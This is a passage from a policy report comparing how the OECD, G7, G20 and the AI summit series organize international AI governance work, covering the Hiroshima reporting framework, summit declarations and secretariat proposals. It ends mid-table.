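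| Country of the reporting organization | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

France accounts for the whole increase. No French organization reported in 2025, and ten did in the year France held the presidency. A host can evidently recruit companies at home, but the total from other countries stayed at 25.

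OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both rounds, and Google appears to have done so too. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, joined in 2026. Meta, xAI and Mistral AI have not reported in either round, and no Chinese company has. The first round was open only to organizations based in countries that belonged to the OECD or the partnership, or had adopted the OECD's Recommendation. China met none of these conditions.

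The ministers who met in Paris commended the new version (G7, 2026) but did not ask the OECD to verify the reports. They planned talks on making methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare. The OECD would take part, along with members of an international network on AI measurement and evaluation.

Most of the OECD's other work for the French presidency was about getting more businesses to use AI. It helped the G7 develop an online tool that small companies can use to check how ready they are for AI, and wrote a discussion paper on the benefits of open AI models. It was also studying how governments buy AI. In *G7 France*, a book published for the Évian summit, OECD secretary-general Cormann mentions further OECD work on children's safety online. The book also gives the OECD's estimate that AI could add 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in G7 countries over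 the next decade.

Organisations other than the OECD also contributed to the presidency's analysis. Inria, a French public research institute, led a paper on AI agents, and the Open Source Initiative helped with a text on what "open" AI means.

The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. The OECD accepts reports throughout the year and can publish them without a new request. Its next study will cover the reports it receives by 15 January, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. But if the French companies joined because a host was enthusiastic, some of them could drop out under a less interested host.

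### Companies reviewing themselves

The OECD states on its website that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" the reports it publishes, and that each organization is responsible for the accuracy of its own report. It also says that taking part does not certify that a company follows the code.

A company reporting under the Hiroshima process chooses its own examples and decides how much to reveal, unlike a country under peer review at the Financial Stability Board. The OECD has no reviewer to check whether the company has left out an embarrassing failure.

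Governments also accept peer review as a duty of membership, whereas a company can stop reporting. Nine of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not reported again by the end of November 2026, although the OECD encourages annual updates. If the OECD insisted on inspecting companies' records, more would probably leave. It could still ask them to say which of their claims an outside auditor has checked, as Bogen and colleagues recommend. That would help readers tell evidence from assertion without requiring the OECD to inspect the records itself.

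### Do the reports tell anyone anything?

To answer the questions in the reports, a company has to find out who is responsible for each risk and bring together policies that different departments wrote separately. Bogen and colleagues found that this can expose gaps and help staff agree on common terms. The reports also let a business choosing an AI supplier read how several candidates say they test their systems and deal with failures.

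The 2026 round also shows that a common questionnaire can reveal gaps in how organizations assess risk. Of the 31 organizations that reported by September, 26 build or use AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of these described specific ways of identifying the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, which includes the model, the tools an agent can use and the data it can reach. Governments would want to know about this gap, because an agent that can send payments is more dangerous than the same model without access to a bank account.

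The lower figure, eight, is probably more informative than the higher one, twenty. Companies have reason to advertise good practices, so a practice that few of them mention is likely to be uncommon. But a company may have assessed its systems thoroughly and not thought to write it down.

Criticism of the reports is mainly about their content. Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Many companies did not make clear which practices were already in use and which were only planned. They described red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but rarely gave results such as error rates. The questions were partly at fault, because many asked whether an organization did something but not how.

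A third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. Some large developers mostly pointed to policies they had already published, so readers who knew those policies learned little. Linked pages can also change after a report is published, which makes it harder to tell what the company claimed at the time. Smaller companies, with fewer documents to link to, tended to answer more directly.

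Companies have mixed feelings about making comparison easier. A company with strong safeguards gains little from reporting if customers cannot see that its rivals are worse, while one with weak safeguards benefits from vague answers. Bogen and colleagues summarize interviews that University of Tokyo researchers conducted with 11 reporting organizations. The researchers met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports. Fewer than half of the 17 organizations that had advised on the framework's design submitted a report in the first round, so familiarity with the project was not a strong incentive to report.

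Bogen and colleagues are fairly independent judges, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon give money to the Brookings Institution and one co-author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. They disclose this, and their criticism of the large developers makes it hard to accuse them of protecting those companies. Unlike the OECD and the Tokyo researchers, they also surveyed people who had not submitted reports. About half of the 110 respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The respondents were found through LinkedIn and professional mailing lists, so the wider public is probably even less aware of it.

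*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined annual reports and other public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. The study does not assess the Hiroshima reports, which it calls "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". But its findings suggest that companies leave out some risks when they choose what to disclose, which is a good reason to ask them about a fixed list.

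Supporters of voluntary reporting can cite climate reporting as a precedent. In 2017, a task force created by the Financial Stability Board published recommendations for companies' climate reports. As more companies used them, regulators gained a common format that they could later make compulsory. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to European competitors once they had to report them.

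The comparison gives the OECD's work a plausible long-term purpose, but the British companies were obeying a legal requirement. Their emissions are also measured in tonnes, so an outsider can compare one year with the next. Companies that report on AI have no agreed unit for how well they manage risk. The tick-box answers in version 2.0 are a small step towards one, though they record what companies say they do, not whether it works.

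### The AI work on the six functions

The scores cover the OECD's work for the G7 on the Hiroshima process, together with the principles and the partnership it supports.

| Function | Score | Who did the work, and how well |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Strong | OECD staff carried the project through several presidencies and keep both rounds of reports online |
| Drafting | Strong | G7 governments agreed the code, and the OECD wrote and revised the questionnaire |
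| Logistics | Strong | The OECD runs the reporting website and the partnership's secretariat, while G7 hosts run their own meetings |
| Analysis | Mixed | OECD staff study each round, but they depend on what companies choose to reveal |
| Monitoring | Weak | Companies describe themselves, nobody verifies the answers, and several large developers have not reported |
| Contact with outsiders | Mixed | Companies and researchers helped with the design, but many countries' companies could not report |

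Japan has tried to involve more governments in the Hiroshima process through a Friends Group, which had grown to 57 countries and one region by January 2026. Bogen and colleagues pointed out that organizations from 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, could not submit a report under the first version's rules. Their governments had endorsed the process, but a company in Lagos, for example, could not show through the OECD that it followed the code.

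## Who has done the work between the AI summits

The OECD opened the Hiroshima reporting framework to companies three days before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but at the G7's request. Governments at the AI summits have praised the OECD's work and let it present new projects there, but they have never asked it for a report in their declarations. Each host government has done most of the work with its own officials. Governments at the summits have commissioned one major analysis, a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, and Britain set up a separate secretariat for it.

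### The hosts' own officials

Britain published its objectives for the first summit on 4 September 2023, eight weeks before about 150 people met at Bletchley Park. Britain also wrote a discussion paper on the risks of the most advanced AI and a guide to safety practices for companies building it, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). British institutions such as the Royal Society hosted talks beforehand. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's adviser on AI, led the British effort, which included setting up an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

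De Zoete then served as a lead negotiator for the second summit, which Britain and South Korea organized together in May 2024. He later helped write Velasco and colleagues' proposal for reforming the series. They say Seoul repeated Bletchley's format, with a day for ministers from a larger group of countries and a session for a smaller group of leaders, this time online. Ministers commended South Korea and Britain as co-chairs in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The series did not yet need a formal handover because the summits were only six months apart and Britain helped run both.

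France built a larger structure for the Paris summit. It set up five workstreams, on public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust and global governance, according to Velasco's *The AI Summit Series*. India co-chaired the summit, and a French and an Indian official led the governance group. The group met over seven months and included 29 countries, six international organizations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups, according to Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

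The group compiled a review of other organizations' work on AI governance, based on what those organizations declared. Its leaders decided not to publish the review because they had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to verify it. They left it with the group's members, the organizations concerned and the people carrying out a UN agreement on digital cooperation. A permanent staff would have had time to check the entries, but legitimacy would have been harder to provide because some governments might object to anyone grading their initiatives.

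India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology organized the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, under a national programme called the IndiaAI Mission, according to *Building Momentum* by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with AI companies and civil society groups. Abhishek Singh, who had co-led the Paris governance group, came from the same ministry. India therefore started with some first-hand knowledge of the previous summit, as South Korea had with Britain's help.

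The hosts also circulated draft declarations in advance. EU governments received the Paris text on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The covering note listed only a minor change to the title, so the wording was probably settled by then. A year later, they received a revised New Delhi draft eight days before the summit, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). G7 sherpas, by contrast, can still be arguing over a communiqué on the night a summit opens.

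Finishing a text early did not ensure that everyone signed it. In Paris, 58 countries signed, but the United States and Britain did not, even though Britain had started the series. Both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi but is missing from the Seoul texts.

Record-keeping has depended on each host. Britain, "as Chair of the Summit", published summaries of the Bletchley roundtables the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023 Roundtable Chairs' Summaries* (UK Government, 2023). Sources differ on how many endorsements the New Delhi declaration received. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), on the website of the Embassy of India, Belgrade, lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, 89 in all. *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on the Indian public information site Vikaspedia, gives 91. Both counts may have been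 correct when they appeared, because countries can join late, as New Zealand did when it joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit.

*The AI Action Summit and beyond*, a guest post on the OECD's AI website, argued that the summits needed a shared online platform for discussions, decisions and action points because no central institution hosts the summits. The OECD could run such a platform, but the post did not suggest that it should.

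### A science report with its own secretariat

At Bletchley, governments agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the most advanced AI systems. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had inspired the idea and that countries would nominate experts (UK Government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) describes the plan for a report on AI's capabilities and risks. As summit host, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. Leading academics would support him, and representatives of the countries at the summit and other partners would form an advisory panel. Britain would set up a secretariat to support Bengio and the panel. The report would summarize existing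 research without recommending policies, and would be published before the next summit.

This is the closest the series has come to a G20 tasking, because governments agreed on a specific piece of work with a deadline. They had an interim version by the Seoul summit, where ministers looked forward to receiving the final report before the Paris summit. It was later called the International AI Safety Report.

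The G20 usually assigns work to an organization with its own budget and members, such as the IMF. The science report had neither at the start, so a host government supplied its staff. Britain created the report's secretariat to support its chair and panel, not to prepare the next summit or check what participants had done since the last one.

Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions Bengio's report. In Paris, participants instead reaffirmed their commitment to start an independent scientific panel under the UN. Governments may still have been reading the report, but they no longer described it as a joint project of the summits.

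### What the declarations ask of the OECD

Participants in the four summits agreed on six main texts, three of them at Seoul. The others are *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the Paris statement (2025, available on the Prime Minister of Canada's website) and the New Delhi declaration. The table counts every reference in these texts to the OECD or the UN, including their agreements, agencies and programmes. A reference is a request if participants ask for work with a report due, and a welcome if they praise or support existing work. A name in a list counts as a passing reference.

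| Agreed text | OECD requests | OECD welcomes | OECD passing | UN requests | UN welcomes | UN passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Seoul Statement of Intent (leaders) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Paris statement | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
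| New Delhi declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **0** | **4** | **11** |

The OECD received no requests. The leaders at Seoul welcomed its updated AI principles and listed it among the bodies they wanted to engage with. The Paris participants named it once, in a list of existing initiatives.

The ten countries that signed the Seoul Declaration were the only group to welcome the OECD, and all of them except Singapore are OECD members. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, agreed on a longer statement that does not mention the OECD.

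The UN's higher total also overstates its role. Four of its 15 mentions refer to the Sustainable Development Goals, which governments cite in documents on almost any subject. The leaders at Seoul awaited a final report from the UN's advisory body on AI, but the Secretary-General had set up that body. The strongest support for the UN came in Paris, where participants backed a UN dialogue on AI governance and the scientific panel. The General Assembly had already adopted both plans in its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

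No other organization was asked for a report by a set date either. The G7 appears four times, mostly because of the Hiroshima process, the G20 and the Council of Europe twice each, and the Global Partnership on AI once. The Paris participants also welcomed an observatory on the energy impact of AI, to be set up with the International Energy Agency. This is continuing work for an international organization, but the statement sets no date for results.

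Britain paid the OECD more attention in its own summary of Bletchley than the participants did in their declaration. The summary mentions the OECD at least four times, once in passing and three times to welcome its research, its policy guidance and the planned review of its AI principles. It mentions the UN and its agencies at least nine times. In the statement on the science report, Britain named the OECD once, among the organizations whose work the report by the summit's experts should inform.

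Governments and companies also made side pledges at the summits. One from Paris, the French Ministry of Labour's *Pledge for a trustworthy AI* (2025), again cites work that was already under way, an OECD recommendation on AI in the labour market due for adoption later that year.

The count covers only what governments asked for jointly and in public. A host can ask an organization for a paper by letter or through a working group, and the declaration need not mention it. For example, the OECD said it had prepared a guide for the New Delhi summit on retraining workers. The Indian organizers may well have asked for it, but that would be a request from one host, whereas all the members agree to a G20 tasking.

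### What the OECD brought to the summits

The OECD was most active in New Delhi. Its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, spoke there on 20 February 2026, and a transcript is in Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact* (2026). The day before, the OECD released an index of how well countries follow its Recommendation on AI, and guidance on how companies should check for harm from their AI systems. Cormann also said the Hiroshima framework was launched at the Paris summit, which gave the G7's project a larger audience.

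The OECD and the International Labour Organization jointly produced the guide to retraining workers, the *Equitable AI Transitions Playbook*. Cormann said they had developed it "for this summit". The New Delhi declaration takes note of a "playbook on AI workforce development", which may be the same document, but doesn't name its author.

The Global Partnership on AI held its ministerial council in New Delhi on the day of Cormann's speech and admitted Malta and Saudi Arabia, which raised its membership to 46 countries. The OECD also planned sessions on open-source safety tools, company reporting, AI incidents and farming, and promised practical help to the summit's working group on skills, according to *Turning AI ambition into action*, a post on its website.

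Cormann's figures came from work that the OECD does all year. Its staff count AI incidents reported in the news, and the monthly average rose from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025. Growing press interest in AI probably explains part of the increase. The staff also estimated that AI companies now receive 61 percent of the world's venture capital, up from 30 percent three years earlier.

This analysis is useful, and a host can get it without hiring economists. But the OECD chose most of these projects to serve its own members and standards. A country could score well on the new index, for instance, while ignoring everything it agreed to at the AI summits.

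### Promises and the companies that made them

AI companies have had a larger role at these summits than at the G7 or the G20. At Bletchley, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union held a joint session with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models. Seven developers had published their safety policies before the summit, and participants pressed them to go further.

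At Seoul, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that at the Paris summit they would present plans for managing the risks of their models, so that summit served as a deadline. Velasco argues that a forum for governments alone, such as the G20, could not have produced these commitments.

Britain's AI Safety Institute and similar bodies elsewhere kept working on testing between summits. By early 2025, nine countries and the European Union's AI Office had joined an international network of such institutes, according to Velasco and colleagues. The institutes give the summits some permanent technical staff, but each works for its own government. China was not in the network, and Velasco and colleagues warned that relying heavily on the network could make the Chinese feel excluded.

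The series has no comparable arrangement for checking promises. At Bletchley, Britain said it would act on the conclusions itself. In Paris, participants noted the companies' earlier commitments and looked forward to following up on their own commitments at four events outside the series, including a summit in Kigali and China's World AI Conference. The Seoul ministers also wanted proposals before Paris on when a model's risks become severe, but they did not assign the task to anyone.

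The New Delhi summit added to the work that has to be done between summits. In its declaration, participants noted or recognized a long list of voluntary outputs, including a platform for sharing successful uses of AI, a collection of safety tools and a network of scientific institutions. Someone has to keep these up to date, but the declaration does not name anyone to do it.

After the summit, Partnership on AI pledged to track progress on commitments from all four meetings. It can ask governments questions that a host would avoid, but it cannot make them answer. The record is also easy to confuse, even for Partnership on AI. Its own post praised the Delhi declaration for emphasizing multilingual models and data about real-world use, but neither subject appears in the text that governments endorsed. They may come from a separate document agreed at the same summit.

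### The four summits on the six functions

| Function | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Britain published summaries of the talks | Britain posted the agreed texts | The governance group kept its review private | India published the declaration, but counts of endorsers differ | Weak |
| Drafting | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France | India | Mixed |
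| Logistics | Britain | South Korea and Britain | France | India's IT ministry | Strong |
| Analysis | British papers | Interim science report | Working groups and the full science report | OECD and others | Mixed |
| Monitoring | Britain promised to act on the results | Companies had to present plans by Paris | Left to other events | A non-profit offered to track promises | Weak |
| Contact with outsiders | Leaders met AI companies | Companies signed commitments | Companies and civil society joined working groups | Companies and non-profits spoke at official events | Strong |

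Drafting scores lower than logistics because the signatories kept changing. Contact with outsiders scores high mainly because of the companies. Civil society groups had a larger role in Paris than at Bletchley, but each new host can decide how much access to give them.

### How a country becomes host

The series has no written procedure for choosing hosts. By the end of the Bletchley summit, participants knew that South Korea and France would host the next two. Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco noted that nobody had announced plans for what would follow it. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, put securing the future of the series first among three measures of success.

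The guest post on the OECD's website suggested criteria for choosing a host, such as a record of work on AI governance and enough diplomatic neutrality to attract both the United States and China. It also reported a poll of more than 800 people at a conference on AI and law. The candidates included India and Switzerland, which became the next two hosts.

Switzerland will host the summit in Geneva in 2027. Its Federal Office of Communications was aiming for the second quarter but had not fixed a date, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*, an account of a meeting with Swiss officials before July 2026. The officials also said the United Arab Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting later summits. Velasco and colleagues reported in July 2026 that hosts had been announced through 2028, but it is unclear whether the 2028 host is one of those two countries.

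Official texts show some cooperation between successive hosts, but only two at a time. Britain, the previous host, co-chaired the Seoul summit, and India, the next host, co-chaired the one in Paris. None of the six agreed texts sets up a troika or requires a host to brief its successor. The Paris and New Delhi texts do not mention the next summit.

The Swiss have relied partly on outsiders to prepare for the summit. Two organizations, ICT4Peace and GenAI Zürich, held a roundtable on 1 April 2026, collected written suggestions and sent the government a report on what the summit should do. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes the exercise, which gave companies, researchers and civil society a chance to comment a year before the summit. The government does not have to follow the two organizations' advice.

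### A small team that would stay

Velasco and colleagues published their plan for a more permanent structure on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. They described three kinds of secretariat:

| Option | How it would work | Their examples | Main weakness, in their view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host does the work, perhaps with a small support team | The G7, and the G20 with its troika | Records and knowledge can get lost |
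| Hybrid | A core team stays for several summits, and the host still shapes the agenda | The OECD's role for the G20 | It needs continuing money and coordination |
| Formal secretariat | An independent permanent staff supports every summit | The OECD for the Global Partnership on AI | It is expensive and could make the series less flexible |

They recommended the hybrid, in which a small permanent unit would keep the records and handle routine operations, and each host would add its own people for the year. The unit could grow if the series took on more work. In discussing the options, they do not say how many people the unit would need, which organization would employ them or who would pay.

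Velasco and colleagues called the OECD's role for the G20 a possible example of the hybrid but added that it was controversial, citing the 2011 article by Wouters and Van Kerckhoven. The example also fits only loosely, because the OECD supplies the G20 with analysis, reviews and draft rules, whereas the proposed team would stay with the summits themselves. Velasco and colleagues also wrote that if an international organization served as the formal secretariat, countries outside it, such as China in the OECD's case, might not trust it.

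The proposed team would work with a troika of hosts, as in the G20. Countries would bid to host, the right to bid would rotate among regions where possible, and each host would be confirmed two years in advance. The three hosts would agree on a plan covering several summits. Officials would hold a technical meeting between annual summits to check progress and prepare proposals for the leaders.

The participants would split into two tracks. The first would cover the most advanced AI and consist of countries with large AI industries, strong research or well-developed rules. Leading companies could join as observers. The second would cover the public benefits of AI, and the host could invite a much broader group. The first track would choose the hosts and set its own agenda, while the host would set the agenda of the second.

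Velasco and colleagues wanted a committee of first-track countries to keep a plan for several years, but they also wrote that hosts should have the final say over what their summit delivers. They did not explain what would happen if a host used that authority to ignore the plan. G20 members ran into the same difficulty in 2025, when some of them proposed joint objectives for the troika.

The authors knew the summits well, which strengthens their account of the series' weaknesses, but some of them also had an interest in what the paper recommends. De Zoete had helped run two of the summits, and Bengio chaired the science report. Two others worked for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that could gain a seat. The paper says that not all of its 30 authors agree with every recommendation.

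Velasco and colleagues returned to the subject on 15 July 2026, in *The Future of the AI Summit Series: One Year Later*. The summits had grown and more countries were taking part, but they found that the series still had an "ad hoc secretariat" and informal rules, and that each host still set its own agenda. They thought this limited the series' long-term effect on policy. They again called for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, a coordinated agenda and technical meetings between summits.

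Governments had made progress on one point. The original paper proposed that they name hosts for the next three summits within six months. They had done so by July 2026, with hosts announced through 2028, but more than a year after the paper appeared. Naming a host is relatively easy because the host government volunteers to pay. A permanent team would need several governments to share the cost in years when none of them gets the credit for hosting.

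### Free hosts or the United Nations

Velasco and colleagues also described the case for letting each host decide how to run its summit. A prime minister or president who can shape a summit around national priorities has a reason to spend money on it and call other leaders personally. The host's negotiators can use that attention to get commitments from companies and governments. Fixed rules might discourage both hosts and guests, and the early summits succeeded without them. Velasco and colleagues concede that the personal efforts of the British and French leaders may explain part of that success.

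Because of this freedom, the later summits lost Bletchley's focus on safety. Seoul added innovation and inclusion, Paris covered five broad subjects, and the New Delhi declaration had seven themes, only one of which was security. The London defence institute RUSI complained in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that Paris had turned to promoting AI instead of confronting its gravest risks. Others saw the change as a correction. The OECD's post on New Delhi argued that debates on AI often centre on long-term risks and should give more weight to health care, schools and jobs.

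A permanent team would not settle that disagreement. It could remind a host what earlier summits had promised on safety, but a government that wanted to discuss farming or jobs could still do so. The DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) called for the Geneva summit to establish ways of cooperating that would last beyond a single host's term.

Moving the work to the UN would solve some of these problems, because the UN already has permanent staff and gives every country a seat. Its Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Since the UN has both this dialogue and a scientific panel, a separate summit series with its own secretariat and science report could look like duplication. Singh and Verdier meant their Paris group's work to feed into the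 UN.

Velasco and colleagues replied that a meeting of nearly every country would find it harder to agree on anything specific. They preferred a series of smaller summits that would share information with the UN and coordinate dates with it. Their argument is strongest on company commitments, which the summits obtained in six months. It is weaker on legitimacy, because the countries left out of the first track would have no vote on the rules for the most powerful systems, even if those systems affected them.

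The United States may also affect how close the summits can get to the UN. It did not sign the Paris statement, which mentions the UN seven times, but it endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention it. This is weak evidence, since the two texts differ in many other ways. The United States also signed the Seoul Declaration, which mentions the UN five times, in 2024 under President Biden.

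The choice of Geneva has exposed another difficulty with the two-track plan. Velasco and colleagues wanted only first-track members to be eligible as hosts, and gave a provisional list of 15 countries and the European Union, which includes Japan and the United Arab Emirates but not Switzerland. Yet they also wanted neutral venues that would attract all the major AI powers, and Switzerland fits that description better than most of the countries on their list.

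## What the cases share and where the comparison with AI summits fails

The Swiss officials preparing the 2027 Geneva summit will do most of the jobs that a G7 or G20 host does, but they have no equivalent of the IMF or the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to carry part of the work from one host to the next. The OECD has staff, AI projects and a place on the summit programme, but whether it fills that role depends on who asked for its work and who uses it.

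### Who did the work in each case

The table lists who did most of each job, with a score for how reliably they did it. The G20 row covers the forum's own arrangements, and the bodies it works through have separate rows.

| Case | Memory | Drafting | Logistics | Analysis | Monitoring | Contact with outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | National teams: weak | Host and sherpas: strong | Host: strong | Ministries, OECD and IMF: mixed | Members themselves: weak | Host: mixed |
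| Financial Action Task Force | Own staff: strong | Staff and working groups: strong | Own staff, at the OECD: strong | Members: strong | Other governments: strong | Staff and members: mixed |
| G20 | Troika and outside archives: weak | Host and sherpas: strong | Host: strong | International organizations: strong | Members and organizations: mixed | Host: mixed |
| Financial Stability Board | Own staff: strong | Staff and committees: strong | Own staff, at the BIS: strong | Regulators and IMF: strong | Other members: mixed | Staff and regional groups: mixed |
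| G20 growth targets | IMF, OECD and World Bank: strong | IMF staff and finance deputies: mixed | Each host: weak | IMF and OECD: strong | IMF, OECD and World Bank: mixed | Nobody in particular: weak |
| International tax | OECD: strong | OECD and member governments: strong | OECD: strong | OECD: strong | Other members: strong | OECD: mixed |
| G7 work on AI | OECD: strong | G7 governments and OECD: strong | OECD: strong | OECD: mixed | Companies themselves: weak | OECD: mixed |
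| AI summits | Each host: weak | Each host: mixed | Each host: strong | Hosts and the science report's staff: mixed | Nobody in particular: weak | Each host: strong |

Hosts are good at organizing meetings and usually at producing a text, but none has kept a good record for its successors. Institutional memory is strong in the five cases where permanent staff hold the files and weak in the three that rely on the host.

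Permanent staff don't guarantee good monitoring, though. The OECD runs both the tax reviews, which score strong, and the Hiroshima reports, which score weak. The scores differ because governments review one another's tax laws, while companies write the Hiroshima reports about themselves. The organizations with the best scores also tend to have the narrowest subjects, so the table doesn't show whether they score well because they have staff or because their job is easier.

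### Competence and control

According to Hagebölling, the more a forum controls an organization, the less competence it gets in return. This tradeoff helps explain why forums choose the organizations they do.

In this theory, an organization's competence has four parts: expertise (knowledge of the subject), capacity (the staff and systems to act on it), credibility (others believe its findings) and legitimacy (others accept its right to act). All four suffer as the forum tightens its control. Hagebölling calls each part's sensitivity to control its "control elasticity", which is low for expertise and capacity and high for credibility and legitimacy.

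Because the rates differ, a forum can do better by using two organizations. Suppose that control runs from 0 to 1, and that full control would reduce an organization's expertise by 20 percent and its credibility by 90 percent, with the losses rising in proportion to control. (The figures are invented.) If the forum gives the whole job to one organization and controls it at 0.5, it gets 90 percent of the possible expertise and 55 percent of the possible credibility. If it instead takes expertise from one organization controlled at 0.9 and credibility from another controlled at 0.1, it gets 82 percent of the expertise and 91 percent of the credibility. Average control is still 0.5, but the forum loses 8 percentage points of expertise and gains 36 of credibility.

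Hagebölling calls this division of labour "differentiation". The closely controlled organizations are usually clubs run directly by a small, like-minded membership. The freer ones are universal organizations such as the IMF, where members customarily decide by consensus, which gives smaller members more say than their votes would.

Hagebölling expects forums to use clubs to write and enforce rules, and universal organizations to get the rules applied around the world. Writing rules mainly takes expertise, and a large membership could most easily dilute a bargain at this stage. Checking whether countries apply the rules requires sensitive information, which governments give more readily to organizations they belong to. Enforcement would also benefit from independence, but universal organizations find it very hard to agree on penalties for their own members. Talks on improving the World Trade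 Organization's system for settling disputes began in 1994 and were still going on when he wrote.

### How well the tradeoff fits

Financial regulation fits it closely. In November 2008 the heads of the IMF and the Financial Stability Forum, Dominique Strauss-Kahn and Mario Draghi, wrote to the G20 that the Forum would develop standards and the IMF would assess whether national authorities applied them. In 2010 the IMF made such assessments compulsory for 25 members with large financial sectors, and later for 29, including several that did not belong to the FSB, the Forum's successor.

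The G7 first hoped to enforce the standards by making them a condition of IMF and World Bank loans. Developing countries objected, so the club took on enforcement itself. From 2011 to 2014 the FSB used IMF and World Bank assessments to publish lists of jurisdictions that fell short on sharing information with foreign supervisors. It has examined more than 60 jurisdictions, most of them outside its membership.

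The design of the growth targets fits the theory. Before the financial crisis, the IMF led consultations on trade imbalances among the United States, China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the euro area. The governments felt little ownership of the process and soon decided not to meet again. After the crisis, the G20 kept control of the guidelines through a working group of its own finance officials and asked the IMF to assess members' policies against them. This arrangement lasted and produced good figures, but members missed the goal they set at Brisbane. The tradeoff helps explain whom a forum asks for help, but it is less useful for explaining whether members then act.

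Tax fits the theory only in part. The OECD wrote the rules, as one would expect of a club, but governments didn't hand the checking to a universal organization. Instead, they opened the OECD's work to outsiders until 147 countries and territories had joined. In the *G20@20 Review* (2025) by South Africa's G20 Presidency, 95 percent of the members surveyed rated the G20's tax work at least somewhat effective, and 75 percent put the two-pillar deal of 2021 among its most effective initiatives. The treaty for the first pillar has still not taken effect, and African governments took their complaints to the United Nations. Legitimacy was the weak point, as the theory predicts, but governments tried to strengthen it by enlarging the club.

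Britain seems to have deliberately given up some control over the AI summits' science report to make it more credible. It supplied the staff, but it gave the chair to an academic from another country and let governments nominate experts to advise him. The Paris working group on governance kept its review of other organizations' work private and lacked two of Hagebölling's four parts, capacity and legitimacy.

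The tradeoff explains little about the Hiroshima reports. Nobody has shown that G7 governments distort the OECD's findings. The reports are weak because companies decide what to disclose, and giving governments more or less control over the OECD would not change that.

### Are promises kept more often when they name an organization?

If international organizations make up for the lack of a secretariat, members might be expected to keep a commitment more often when it involves such an organization. Researchers in Toronto and Moscow have data that bear on this. After each summit, they identify the commitments in the official texts, choose a set of important ones, and score every member on each: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or doing the opposite.

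The average of these scores runs from −1 to +1. Adding 1 and dividing by 2 converts it to a percentage. If 12 of 20 members comply fully, 4 partly and 4 not at all, the average is (12 − 4) ÷ 20, or +0.40, which converts to 70 percent. This percentage is not the share of members that complied fully, which is 60 percent in this example.

Some commitments contain what the researchers call a catalyst, a feature that might encourage governments to comply, such as a deadline. Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018), in *G20 Commitments with Catalysts*, counted 617 of these among the 1,656 commitments that leaders made from 2008 to 2015. The share fell from 68 percent at Pittsburgh in 2009 to 24 percent at Brisbane in 2014. Compliance for each type appears in a companion table, *G20 Compliance on Commitments by Catalyst Type* by Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2018). The last column here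 converts their scores:

| Catalyst | Commitments made | Commitments assessed | Average score | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
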